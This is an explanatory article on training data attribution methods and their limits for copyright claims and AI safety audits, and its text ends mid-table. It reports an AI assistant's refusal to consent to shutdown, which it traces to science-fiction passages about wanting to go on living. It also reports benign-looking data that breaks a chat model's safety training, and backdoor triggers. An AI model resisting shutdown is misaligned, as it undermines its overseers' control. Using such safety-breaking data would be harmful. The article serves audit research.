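# Training data attribution in copyright disputes and AI safety audits

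## What training data attribution measures, and what each kind of audit asks of it

Training data attribution (TDA) estimates how much each item in an AI model's training data contributed to something the model later produced, such as a song, a paragraph or a picture, or to a habit, such as giving dangerous medical advice. Rights holders want these estimates to learn whether a generated work draws on theirs and what they are owed for it. Safety auditors want to find the data that made a model misbehave so that someone can remove it. *Data Attribution* (Ma, 2025) lists "unsafe training data detection, and copyright compensation" as applications of one family of techniques.

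### Training, loss and gradients

A generative model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training example is one item of the data used to set them, such as a passage of text, a captioned picture or a ten-second clip of music. The loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. A language model predicts text piece by piece, and its loss on each piece is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that piece. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Training repeatedly computes gradients on a few examples at a time and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

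Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining uses a very large general collection of text, images or sound. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers. Retraining means running a stage again from its start, typically with some of the data changed. The stage matters a lot because someone with modest hardware can repeat a small fine-tuning run many times, while almost nobody can repeat the pretraining of a large model even once.

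An attribution method scores each pair of training example and query, where the query is the output or behaviour whose sources someone wants to find. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a positive score means the example pushed the model towards the behaviour, a negative score means it pushed the model away, and the size shows how strongly. The number of scores grows quickly. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned music generators on 30,000 clips and had them produce 480 pieces, so every attribution method they tried yielded 14.4 million scores per model. The survey also describes work that scores individual words, groups of examples and whole domains of data, and for a rights holder the natural unit is probably the catalogue.

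### Three questions that share a word

A songwriter might hear an AI-generated track that sounds like one of her songs. She could ask whether her song was in the training data, whether the track resembles it, or whether the track would have been different if the model had not been trained on her song. People call all of these "attribution", but they need different evidence. Even if her song was in the training data and the track resembles it, that does not show that training on the song changed the track.

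Anyone who holds the dataset can check whether a song is in it. Outsiders have to guess through membership inference, which uses signals such as the model's loss on the song. Deng and colleagues distinguish membership inference, which gives a yes or no answer, from attribution methods, which typically assume that the full training set is already known. So the songwriter has to know that a company used her song before a TDA tool can help her.

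Resemblance is a comparison between two works, which a program can make without using the model. The standard tool for text is BM25, a decades-old search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Deng and colleagues include a few such methods in their survey but note that, strictly, the methods fall outside its definition because they don't depend on how the model behaves.

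Strictly speaking, TDA tries to estimate a counterfactual effect, which is how a model's behaviour would change if some training examples were removed and the model retrained. This effect can be large for examples that don't resemble the output and small for examples that do. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues on a small language model that had learned a set of facts. The experimenters deleted training examples and retrained the model, choosing the deletions with BM25, with a gradient-based method called TRAK, or from a list of the examples that actually stated the facts. Deleting TRAK's choices damaged the model's recall more than deleting the examples that stated the facts. However, BM25 often beats attribution methods at finding the text that states a fact. Part of its lead comes from benchmarks in which question and source share most of their words,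 and the lead shrinks when researchers paraphrase the text. Deng and colleagues also report that influence and factual support seem to match more closely in newer, larger models.

Han and colleagues cite earlier work on music with a similar result. On average, a recording's similarity to a generated piece was a poor guide to its influence on that piece, although the two measures matched for the most influential recordings. Some recordings that sounded like the output had made the model less likely to produce it.

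Even researchers use "attribution" in more than one sense. *DataDignity* uses "training data attribution" to mean finding documents that support a model's answer. Its trained scoring model placed the right document in the top ten for 52.2% of queries, averaged across nine language models, compared with 35.0% for the best search baseline. Finding these documents is useful for checking an answer, but a match does not measure what the model would have written without the document.

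### Four families of methods, and a test for them

Most of the tools that people now propose for audits belong to one of four families.

- Influence functions use gradients to estimate the effect of slightly reducing one training example's weight. They require no retraining, but they do require the model's parameters and some approximation of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.
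- Datamodels begin with many retrainings, each on a random subset of the data. A simple function, usually a weighted sum, then predicts the model's output from the list of examples present, and each example's weight is its score.
- Unlearning-based attribution makes a model forget the generated output and records on which training examples its loss changes most. It relies on a hypothesis of symmetry, that the examples most disturbed by forgetting the output are the ones that helped to produce it.
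- Retrieval-based attribution ranks training examples by shared wording, or by the closeness of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for the content of a text, image or sound. It measures resemblance and no effect of training.

The survey also has separate categories for methods that follow an example's effect step by step through training and for methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

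There is no ground truth for any of these scores. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that measuring each example's effect by deleting it and retraining is infeasible for a large language model, because it takes one retraining per example. The measurement is also noisy, because two training runs on identical data differ with their random starting values and data ordering. In a large dataset, this variation usually hides the effect of removing one example.

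Researchers therefore delete examples in bulk. In a removal test, they delete the top-ranked examples for a query, retrain the model, and compare it with one retrained after deleting a random set of equal size. They need the random set because retraining after any deletion changes the model somewhat. Sindlinger and colleagues describe one such test on 15 grammatical constructions. The researchers used filters to find the sentences that contained a construction, then deleted the most influential of the sentences the filters had not caught. Accuracy on the construction fell further than it did after random deletion, so sentences with no obvious connection to the grammar had been helping the model learn it.

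Passing this test is evidence for the ranking as a whole, but only weak evidence about any one item in it. If a method picks 3,000 clips and deleting them changes the output, a few hundred of them may account for the entire change. Redundancy causes the opposite error. If a dataset holds two copies of a song, deleting only one may change nothing, and a method that perfectly predicts the effect of single deletions would then score both copies near zero.

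### Where the methods came from

Influence functions, the oldest and most widely used family of training data attribution methods, were developed for statistics rather than for copyright disputes. A survey by Deng and colleagues traces them to Frank Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd data points can distort an estimate. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. The survey credits the two with early uses that include finding mislabelled training examples and altering training examples so that an image classifier makes a chosen mistake. As late as 2024, *Data Attribution at Scale*, a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning, listed the field's purposes as interpreting and comparing models, curating datasets and assessing the stability of learning algorithms.

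Attribution research began to consider rights holders when generative models arrived. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) opens with the aim that contributors of valuable or copyrighted images be "fairly compensated or credited". Its main finding, that design choices with no theoretical justification outperform justified ones by a large margin, is awkward for that aim. Since then, a few groups have designed systems specifically for rights holders. The survey by Deng and colleagues lists four main applications: payment for data, data selection, fact tracing, and attacks on models and defences against them. Safety work falls mostly under the last of these. Both copyright and safety auditors are using tools that statisticians and machine-learning engineers made for debugging.

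### What a copyright claimant needs

Claimants seek two different things: proof that a generator copied a particular work, under whatever test the court applies, and a share of the money.

A reliable counterfactual would be very valuable for a claim of copying. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, explains in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that working attribution would show whether a similarity comes from copying or from coincidence. He doubts that it will work for the models people care about, because of an experiment by Zheng Dai and David Gifford at MIT. They studied diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise from a random start in many small steps. Instead of one large model, they trained an ensemble of small components, each on a different slice of the data. To see what the ensemble would produce without a given image, they switched off every component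 trained on it, which required no retraining or approximation. Dai and Gifford had set out the approach in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024).

Researchers trained 24 ensembles on collections of 256 to more than 160,000 images and measured, for each generated picture, the largest change that any single removal from the training data could cause. That maximum shrank steadily as the collection grew. With enough data, they could often remove any one image, or every image by a given artist, without changing the picture. The effect also shrank in a small-scale brute-force test with 1,282 separately trained models, so the ensemble design does not seem to be the cause. Whether language models behave the same way is an open question.

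Gifford's conclusion that the models are "not simply copying what they are fed" goes further than the experiment supports. A web-scale dataset may contain hundreds of copies of a famous photograph, and deleting one would leave the output unchanged even if the output reproduced the photograph exactly. The experiment does show that a claimant who relies on the effect of removing a single work will often have nothing to present. Claimants can still use the work's presence in the training data and its close resemblance to the output as evidence. A study for the European Parliament (2025) had already warned that current models offer "no reliable mechanism" for tracing how far an output derives from particular training examples.

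Using attribution to divide payments raises other problems. Han and colleagues mention legal scholars who favour payments that need no attribution, either a general levy for training on copyrighted works or a lump sum tied to the provider's revenue. Author societies in Europe have instead asked for payment when a work has influenced an output, which requires measuring influence in a form that can be divided up. Influence functions are poorly suited to this because, as Deng and colleagues note, most of them fail a condition called efficiency, under which all contributors' scores add up to the total value to be shared. Shapley methods meet this condition in principle, but they usually require too much computation for large generative models.

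Han and colleagues found that in four music generators, under every attribution method they tried, part of each training recording's score was the same whatever the model had generated. They isolated this part by averaging a recording's scores over all 480 outputs, then separated out a second part shared by clusters of similar outputs. Only the remainder was specific to the individual output. A royalty system that used the raw scores would therefore keep paying a few recordings for nearly every song. Earlier studies connect the effect to recordings with unusually large gradients, such as outliers and clips that the model predicts badly. One could argue that these recordings deserve royalties because they shape the whole model, but it is hard to see why being an outlier should earn one.

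Developers of attribution tools currently promise claimants little. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, a Sony AI paper by Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), states that current approaches "lack reliability and robustness" and that this prevents their use in practice. Serrà and colleagues were introducing a replacement, so they had some reason to judge existing methods harshly. That reason doesn't apply to the ethics statement of *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which urges caution about using the paper's own estimates to allocate compensation or assess infringement.

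### What a safety auditor needs

An auditor starts from a behaviour, usually with many instances of it. In the common procedure, as Deng and colleagues describe it, the auditor collects a small set of prompts that bring out the failure, computes the influence of every training example on that set, and treats the highest-ranked examples as suspected causes. The auditor must find both the data behind the behaviour and a change to the data that makes the behaviour go away.

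Resemblance can be a very poor guide here. In a 2024 study that the survey recounts, He and colleagues searched ordinary, harmless-looking instruction data for examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of safe refusals. Fine-tuning on the selected examples was enough to break a chat model's safety training. A reviewer checking that data for dangerous content would have passed all of it. Plainly bad data can also have effects well beyond its subject. For example, fine-tuning on wrong medical advice can make a model broadly harmful, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment.

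In other respects the auditor has the easier job. Deleting the suspected examples and retraining the model is both the removal test and the repair, so a successful repair also confirms the attribution. Paying a royalty provides no such confirmation. Mistakes also do less harm in an audit. If a third of the deleted examples played no part in the problem, the developer loses a little data, whereas a royalty system with the same error rate pays the wrong people. An auditor working inside a company, or on a model with public training data, also already has the access to parameters and data that most of these methods require, while a claimant may have to sue for it.

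Auditors have particular trouble estimating the effect of a group of training examples. Nearly every method scores examples one at a time, so an auditor who deletes the thousand highest-scoring examples is assuming that their joint effect is roughly the sum of their individual effects. Deng and colleagues stress that theory does not support this assumption for influence functions or Shapley values. Examples can duplicate one another's effect, or have an effect only in combination, so a behaviour may remain after all the top-scoring examples are deleted.

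## Influence functions, and a controlled test on language models

An influence function scores a training example by multiplying the gradient of the loss on the query, the inverse of the Hessian, and the gradient of the loss on the training example.

### Deriving the formula

The derivation assumes that training has found the parameters θ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over n training examples. Giving one example, z, a little extra weight ε moves the minimum, and the derivation gives the rate at which it moves as ε changes. A weight of −1/n cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to deleting the example.

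At a minimum the gradient is zero. With the extra weight, this condition becomes

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z) = 0,

where L(z) is the loss on z. A small change in ε changes both terms, and the two changes must cancel. The first term changes by the Hessian H times the movement of the parameters. The second changes by the gradient on z. Starting from ε = 0, the parameters therefore move at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

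Multiplying this rate by −1/n gives the predicted movement of the parameters after a deletion. Multiplying again, by the query's gradient, turns the movement into a predicted change in the loss on the query q:

change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive value means removing z would raise the loss on the query, so z supported the output. Researchers usually drop the 1/n because it is the same for every example and doesn't affect the ranking.

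The training gradient measures how hard z was pulling on the parameters, and in which direction. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a distance, since the same pull moves the parameters much further where the loss is nearly flat than where it is steep. The query's gradient then measures how much that movement changes the query's loss. An example with a strong pull can still score zero if it moves the model only in directions that leave the query's loss unchanged.

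### A worked example

For example, suppose a model with one parameter, θ, estimates the mean of the numbers 1, 2 and 9. The loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², so its gradient is θ − x and its second derivative is 1. The average loss is lowest at θ = 4, where its Hessian is 1.

The formula predicts the effect of removing the 9 by dividing its gradient, 4 − 9 = −5, by three, which gives a change in θ of −1.67. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −2.5.

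Now let the query be the number 1. Its loss is ½ × 3² = 4.5 and its gradient is 3. The formula predicts a change of 3 × −1.67 = −5, which would leave a loss of −0.5. That is impossible, because half a square is never negative. The true loss is 0.125. The other two deletions work the same way:

| Number removed | Predicted θ | True θ | Predicted loss on the query | True loss on the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
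| 1 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 7.5 | 10.125 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 5.00 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 2.33 | 1.50 | −0.5 | 0.125 |

The formula makes two errors here. It uses the curvature of the full dataset, although the deletion removes a third of it. It also treats the query's loss as a straight line, while the real loss flattens out as θ approaches 1. Both errors come from stopping at the first-order term, and they shrink as the example's share of the data gets smaller. With a thousand numbers instead of three, the error in θ would be about 0.1% of the true change. Deleting a large group at once makes the errors large again.

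The signs in the table are all correct, and so is the order from the most supportive number to the most harmful. The sizes are less reliable. According to the formula, removing the 9 has the largest effect, changing the loss by 5, while removing the 1 changes it by 3. Removing the 1 actually changes the loss by 5.6, and removing the 9 changes it by 4.4. An auditor who wants a list of suspect training examples can tolerate these errors, but someone who wants to pay people in proportion to their scores probably can't.

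### What the estimate measures in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has converged on a single best solution and that the Hessian there is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, modern networks have many equally good solutions, and developers typically stop training before reaching any of them. The loss is then flat in some directions, which makes the Hessian impossible to invert, or curves downwards in some, where the formula predicts a parameter change in the wrong direction.

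Practitioners replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is computed as if the network's outputs were a linear function of its parameters and has no negative curvature for the usual losses. They also add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that no direction is completely flat.

These repairs make the formula computable, but they also change what it estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence estimates and real retraining into five parts:

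- Retraining begins again from the initial parameters, while the formula describes a movement away from the trained ones.
- Damping holds the parameters close to where they were.
- If the original training stopped early, further training changes the model for reasons that have nothing to do with the deleted example.
- The formula follows a straight line where the real response curves.
- The numerical method that stands in for inverting the matrix adds an error of its own.

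They deleted 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, and repeated the training after each deletion. The models ranged from logistic regression to a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In logistic regression, which meets the formula's assumptions, all five parts were small. In the neural networks, the first three parts contributed much more than the last two, which are the only real errors of calculation.

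Bae and colleagues therefore defined a target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), that leaves out the first three. It describes a different training problem, which starts from the trained model and raises the loss on a single example, with one penalty for changing the model's predictions on the training data and another for moving its parameters. On five networks that classified handwritten digits, influence estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, but −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch. Twenty deletions per network give only rough correlations, and the randomness of retraining makes them rougher, but these results give no evidence that the estimates predicted the result of retraining.

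The PBRF is closer to the effect of making a model slightly forget an example than to the effect of never training on it. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled data. It is not enough for a songwriter who needs to show that a track would have come out differently had the developer left her song out. The difference matters less to an auditor, who will retrain the model anyway. But auditors usually remove many examples at once, and Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data.

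Researchers have since adopted the new target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a response to the fact that the original formula performed poorly in practice. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses the PBRF instead of the original training objective as the reference for the effect of whole groups of examples. The PBRF is convenient because it is well defined for a network that hasn't finished training. But a method can keep improving on this measure without getting better at predicting what a retrained model would do.

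### Approximating the Hessian

A Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, has about 125 million parameters. Its Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries and fill more than 60,000 terabytes, so every practical method replaces it with something smaller.

The crudest replacement for the Hessian is the identity matrix, which assumes that the loss curves equally in all directions. The score is then the similarity between two gradients. This is exact in the worked example, because the Hessian was 1, but in a network it lets a few directions that most texts share dominate the scores.

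TrackStar, a 2025 method, estimates curvature from how strongly gradients vary together, over both the training data and the queries. It then gives less weight to directions that nearly all queries share. Fitting the estimate takes one pass over the training gradients. The estimate only loosely approximates the Hessian, because it uses the words that actually came next in the text rather than words drawn from the model's own predictions, as the Gauss–Newton matrix requires.

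K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix more closely. It ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the product of the weight's input and an error signal at its output. K-FAC assumes that inputs and error signals vary independently, which lets it replace the layer's curvature matrix with two smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the error signals. In GPT-2 small, the exact curvature matrix for a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 5.6 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have about 10 million in total.

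EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which takes another pass over the data. The correction seems to make little difference. When Sindlinger and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-2-type models, the rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97. The researchers used plain K-FAC for their main results.

An older alternative, LiSSA, approaches the answer in small steps, often thousands of them, without building a matrix. It has to start again for every query.

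### Influence functions reach large language models

Until 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image classifiers with 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

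Grosse et al. first checked their estimates against the PBRF, on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did and took far less time when there were several queries. Both matched it better than estimates that used the identity matrix in place of the Hessian.

Their best-known query is a conversation in which a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant declines and says it would prefer "to continue existing and learning". In the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 training passages shared short strings of words with this reply and little else. One discussed Anglican bishops in the American colonies, and another a coalition crisis in Israel. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The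 next described a man close to death in a desert. These passages have few words in common with the reply but share its theme of wanting to go on living.

Grosse and colleagues read this as evidence that the assistant was imitating characters from its training text. They found no passages nearly identical to the reply, which counts against plain copying. The evidence for imitation is suggestive, but they did not test it by removing the Hal passage or others like it and retraining. The reply also came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the scores came from smaller models that had only been pretrained. The scores can help explain how a model could produce such a reply, but not why the finished assistant gave it. The calculation also covered only part of each network, and the search covered only a fraction of the pretraining text.

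An influence score of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. For the eight queries whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted, no passage reached 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. Still, in a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. A typical reply therefore drew on a great many texts, some much more than others, and hardly any author could claim a noticeable part of it. However, when Grosse and colleagues used a famous passage that the model had memorised as a query, the search returned texts that contained it.

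Grosse and colleagues also found that influence scores were oddly sensitive to word order. They wrote training sentences and scored their influence on a query about an invented country, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Sentences with the description before the name scored high in many different wordings. When the name came first, the score dropped, and removing the description made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. An auditor who relies on these scores could overlook a text that states the relevant fact in the opposite order. They note that full training may also carry knowledge across word orders in ways that an influence function can't detect.

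### A test with a known answer

Grosse and colleagues judged the top passages mostly by reading them, but a reader who looks hard enough can find a connection between almost any two texts. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues at the IT University of Copenhagen set up a test where they knew in advance what the method should find.

They picked a property, such as a point of grammar, and filtered the training corpus for sentences that contained it. They then trained two models with the same initial parameters, one on the whole corpus and one on the corpus without those sentences. If only the first model handled the property correctly, it had presumably learned it from those sentences. An influence function that works should rank them among the most influential.

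The models were of the GPT-2 type, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, the word pieces that language models read. They studied four points of English grammar:

- Reflexive pronouns: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Negative polarity items, which are words like "anymore" that usually need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
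- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Question words that belong with a noun: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

The models had to give the correct sentence of each pair a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. For the attribution test, Sindlinger and colleagues kept only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They scored a sample of five million sentences for each point of grammar and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked contained the property. These are the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, with accuracy and recovery in per cent:

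| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Pairs kept | Recovery, identity | Recovery, TrackStar | Recovery, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Question words | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

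K-FAC came first on all four. The identity matrix came last on three, but it easily beat TrackStar on question words. Even K-FAC's hit rate ranged from more than eight in ten down to three in ten, and someone auditing a real model would not know in advance which kind of case they had.

These figures also benefit from pairing each correct sentence with a wrong one, whereas an auditor normally has only a single output. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by subtracting each one's influence on the wrong sentence from its influence on the correct one, which cancels whatever the pair has in common, such as the topic. When they ranked by the correct sentence alone, the results changed little for quantifiers and question words, but the contrast was essential for reflexives and negative polarity items.

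A miss in this test can still be a correct attribution. Most of the misses that K-FAC ranked highly had some grammatical connection to the query. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" may well have helped the model. The hits were often literal matches, and 96% of those for reflexives contained the same pronoun as the query. BM25, a plain word search, did perfectly on reflexives, matched the best influence method on question words, and did worse on the other two.

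The ground truth also contains errors. When Sindlinger and colleagues checked their filter for question words by hand, they found that 38% of the sentences it caught lacked the property it was meant to detect, and that it missed 38% of the sentences that had it. The recovery rate for question words could therefore be too high or too low. They also trained only one pair of models for each setting, so the table does not show how much the rates would vary between runs.

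### Facts are harder to trace than grammar

Sindlinger and colleagues repeated the test with facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. They trained one model on the general corpus and another on Wikipedia, and tested only facts whose names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. Then they removed every sentence they could find that contained both names and, for less common names, every sentence that contained either.

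Accuracy fell only slightly, from 18.8% to 15.1% on the general corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. The full models had learned 113 and 659 facts respectively, and the filtered models still got more than half of those right (61 and 398), even without the sentences that most obviously taught them. Some of these answers were perhaps good guesses, for example when one candidate is much more common than the others. The filters also probably missed some spellings and aliases. Still, a rights holder can't prove that a model needed her book to learn a fact just by showing that the model can state it.

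For the facts that did disappear, 52 in the general corpus and 261 in Wikipedia, influence functions recovered little. TrackStar did best, but on the general corpus at most 35% of the sentences in its top ten contained both names, and on Wikipedia at most 26% did. K-FAC came close behind. In its top ten for Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and about 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues scale all gradients to the same length so that a few very large ones can't dominate, and they think the fragments appear because this scaling gives too much weight to a single name in a very short sentence.

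Influence functions don't clearly work better on larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 ranked most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

### The case against influence functions, and the replies

The harshest assessment of these methods on language models came two years earlier, when Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that the methods mostly don't work. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed. They then compared three influence methods (LiSSA, DataInf, which is a fast approximation, and a version that uses the identity matrix)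 with RepSim, which ignores gradients and ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal activations on them match its activations on the query.

In the task closest to a safety audit, the researchers mixed 20 harmful examples into the fine-tuning data and used each method to trace harmful replies back to them. When half the data was harmful, the top-ranked example was harmful at least 82% of the time under every method. When only 8% was harmful, the influence methods did far worse. On Llama 2, DataInf ranked a harmful example first for 7.3% of queries and the other two influence methods for less than 1%, compared with 97.7% for RepSim. For a reply that explained insider trading, DataInf's top-ranked example was advice on recycling paper, while RepSim's was instructions for identity theft.

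RepSim was also less accurate beyond its first choice. Li and colleagues took as many of each method's top-ranked examples as there were harmful examples in the data, then counted how many of the harmful ones were included. When 8% of the data was harmful, RepSim found 51% of the harmful examples on Llama 2 but only 16% on Mistral. The influence methods found between 10% and 14%. An auditor trying to remove all the harmful data would have missed a large part of it with any of these methods.

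In the second task, the methods had to match an answer to training examples of the same class. All of them did well on arithmetic problems. On sentence transformations with Llama 2, the influence methods ranked an example of the right class first for 14–39% of queries, while RepSim did so for 100%. The third task used backdoors, which are trigger phrases that make a model misbehave. On Llama 2, the influence methods identified the right poisoned data 72–73% of the time with one trigger but only 26–43% with five, while RepSim scored 100% in both cases.

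Li and colleagues gave three explanations. The first is that damping outweighs the Hessian. Most directions in a large model are nearly flat, so the damped inverse is close to the identity matrix, and the computationally expensive correction changes almost nothing. This would explain why LiSSA and the identity matrix produced such similar results. The second is that nobody can say when fine-tuning has converged, and the influence scores were unstable from one checkpoint to the next. The third, which they consider the most fundamental, is that a change in parameters need not match a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless or harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the harmful data raised the model's rate of compliance with dangerous requests by about 91 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for the harmless data.

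The third explanation is weaker than it looks. An influence function multiplies the parameter change an example causes by the query's gradient, so two changes of equal length can receive very different scores. The first explanation also has a gap, because even if most directions are flat, the training examples' gradients lie mainly in the others, where the Hessian can still make a large difference.

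Later research has answered part of the criticism. Li and colleagues did not test K-FAC or EK-FAC, which have the best record among the approximations. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) tested whether more accurate curvature estimates improve influence scores, and Sindlinger and colleagues cite it for the finding that both methods approximate the Hessian with less error than the identity matrix does. In Sindlinger and colleagues' own experiments, on models trained from scratch, K-FAC recovered two and a half times as many sentences as the identity matrix for reflexive pronouns. For fine-tuned models, they cite one comparison in which EK-FAC predicted the effect of deletions better than TrackStar, and another in which EK-FAC and the identity matrix often performed equally well. Li and colleagues could be right that the Hessian adds little in fine-tuning but wrong about pretraining.

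The paper's scoring also favours methods that look for resemblance, because it assumes that the most influential examples are those in the same category as the query. One check avoids this assumption by fine-tuning new models only on the examples each method selected. On two of the three datasets in the second task, RepSim's selections produced better models than those of the influence methods, so its lead is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the scoring. An auditor who suspects that a small fine-tuning set contains plainly harmful examples should probably try RepSim first, because it needs little compute and reliably finds at least some of them. It is much less clear whether RepSim would help find harmless-looking examples that break a model's safety training, since those examples do not resemble the harm they cause.

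## Datamodels: predicting a model's output from its list of training examples

Datamodels fit a simple formula to the results of real retraining runs, whereas influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

### The original experiment

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. They trained 300,000 image classifiers from scratch, each on a new random half of the photographs, and tested each one on photographs outside the training set. Training one classifier took 17 seconds on a single graphics processor, so a machine with eight processors could train them all in about a week.

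For each test photograph, they recorded the margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. A positive margin means a correct answer. They then predicted the margin for a training subset S as

predicted margin = w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over all examples i in S.

The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of example i. To find the weights, Ilyas and colleagues minimised the average squared error of the predictions plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that any one answer depends on only a few training photographs. Weights fitted without the penalty on 300,000 models gave worse predictions than weights fitted with it on 10,000 models. Each test photograph needs its own 50,000 weights, but the same trained models can be used for every test photograph.

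On new random halves of the training set, the predicted and true margins had a correlation above 0.99. Each true margin was an average over 100 models trained on the same half. The correlation pools many test photographs, so some of it comes from easy photographs that have large margins whichever half is used. But the match was also close for individual photographs, which is surprising because the prediction is a plain sum and training involves hundreds of nonlinear steps.

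### Deleting chosen groups

An auditor deletes chosen examples rather than random halves of the training set, so Ilyas and colleagues tested deletions of chosen groups. They removed 10 to 1,280 photographs at a time, picked in five different ways, and compared the actual change in margin with the sum of the deleted photographs' weights. The rank correlation was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a collection of satellite images. Adding up individual weights worked well here, where the weights had been fitted to the outputs of models trained on whole subsets.

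The researchers also used the weights to search for the smallest group of training photographs whose deletion would make the classifier mislabel a given test photograph. For about half of the 300 test photographs, deleting about 200 training photographs (0.4% of the data) was enough. For a fifth of them, deleting fewer than 40 was enough, while the best competing method required more than 600. When the researchers retrained the classifier without the chosen group, it mislabeled over 90% of the test photographs as predicted.

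A weight fitted on random halves of the training data measures the average effect of adding an example to half the data. This differs from the effect of removing the example from all the data, especially when the dataset contains duplicates. If either of two copies of a song is enough to raise some output by 1, deleting one copy from the full dataset changes nothing. In random halves, a copy makes a difference whenever the other is absent, which is about half the time. Each copy therefore gets a weight of about 0.5, and the two weights add up to about 1, the full effect of the song.

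With ten copies, each copy matters only when the other nine are absent. This happens in about 1 in 512 random halves of the data, so the weights fall to about 0.002. In random tenths, it happens 39% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues also trained models on 10%, 20% and 75% subsets, and found that each fraction predicted the effects of some kinds of deletion better than others. In a royalty system, the choice of fraction would determine how much the owners of frequently copied works received, and the method provides no way to judge which fraction is fair.

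### The linear datamodeling score

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a test for any attribution method that gives each example a score. Researchers train models on random subsets of the training data, then rank the subsets by the sum of their examples' scores and again by the models' outputs. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the two rankings.

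For example, suppose four training examples have weights 2, 1, −1 and 0.5 for some query:

| Subset | Predicted output | Actual output | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
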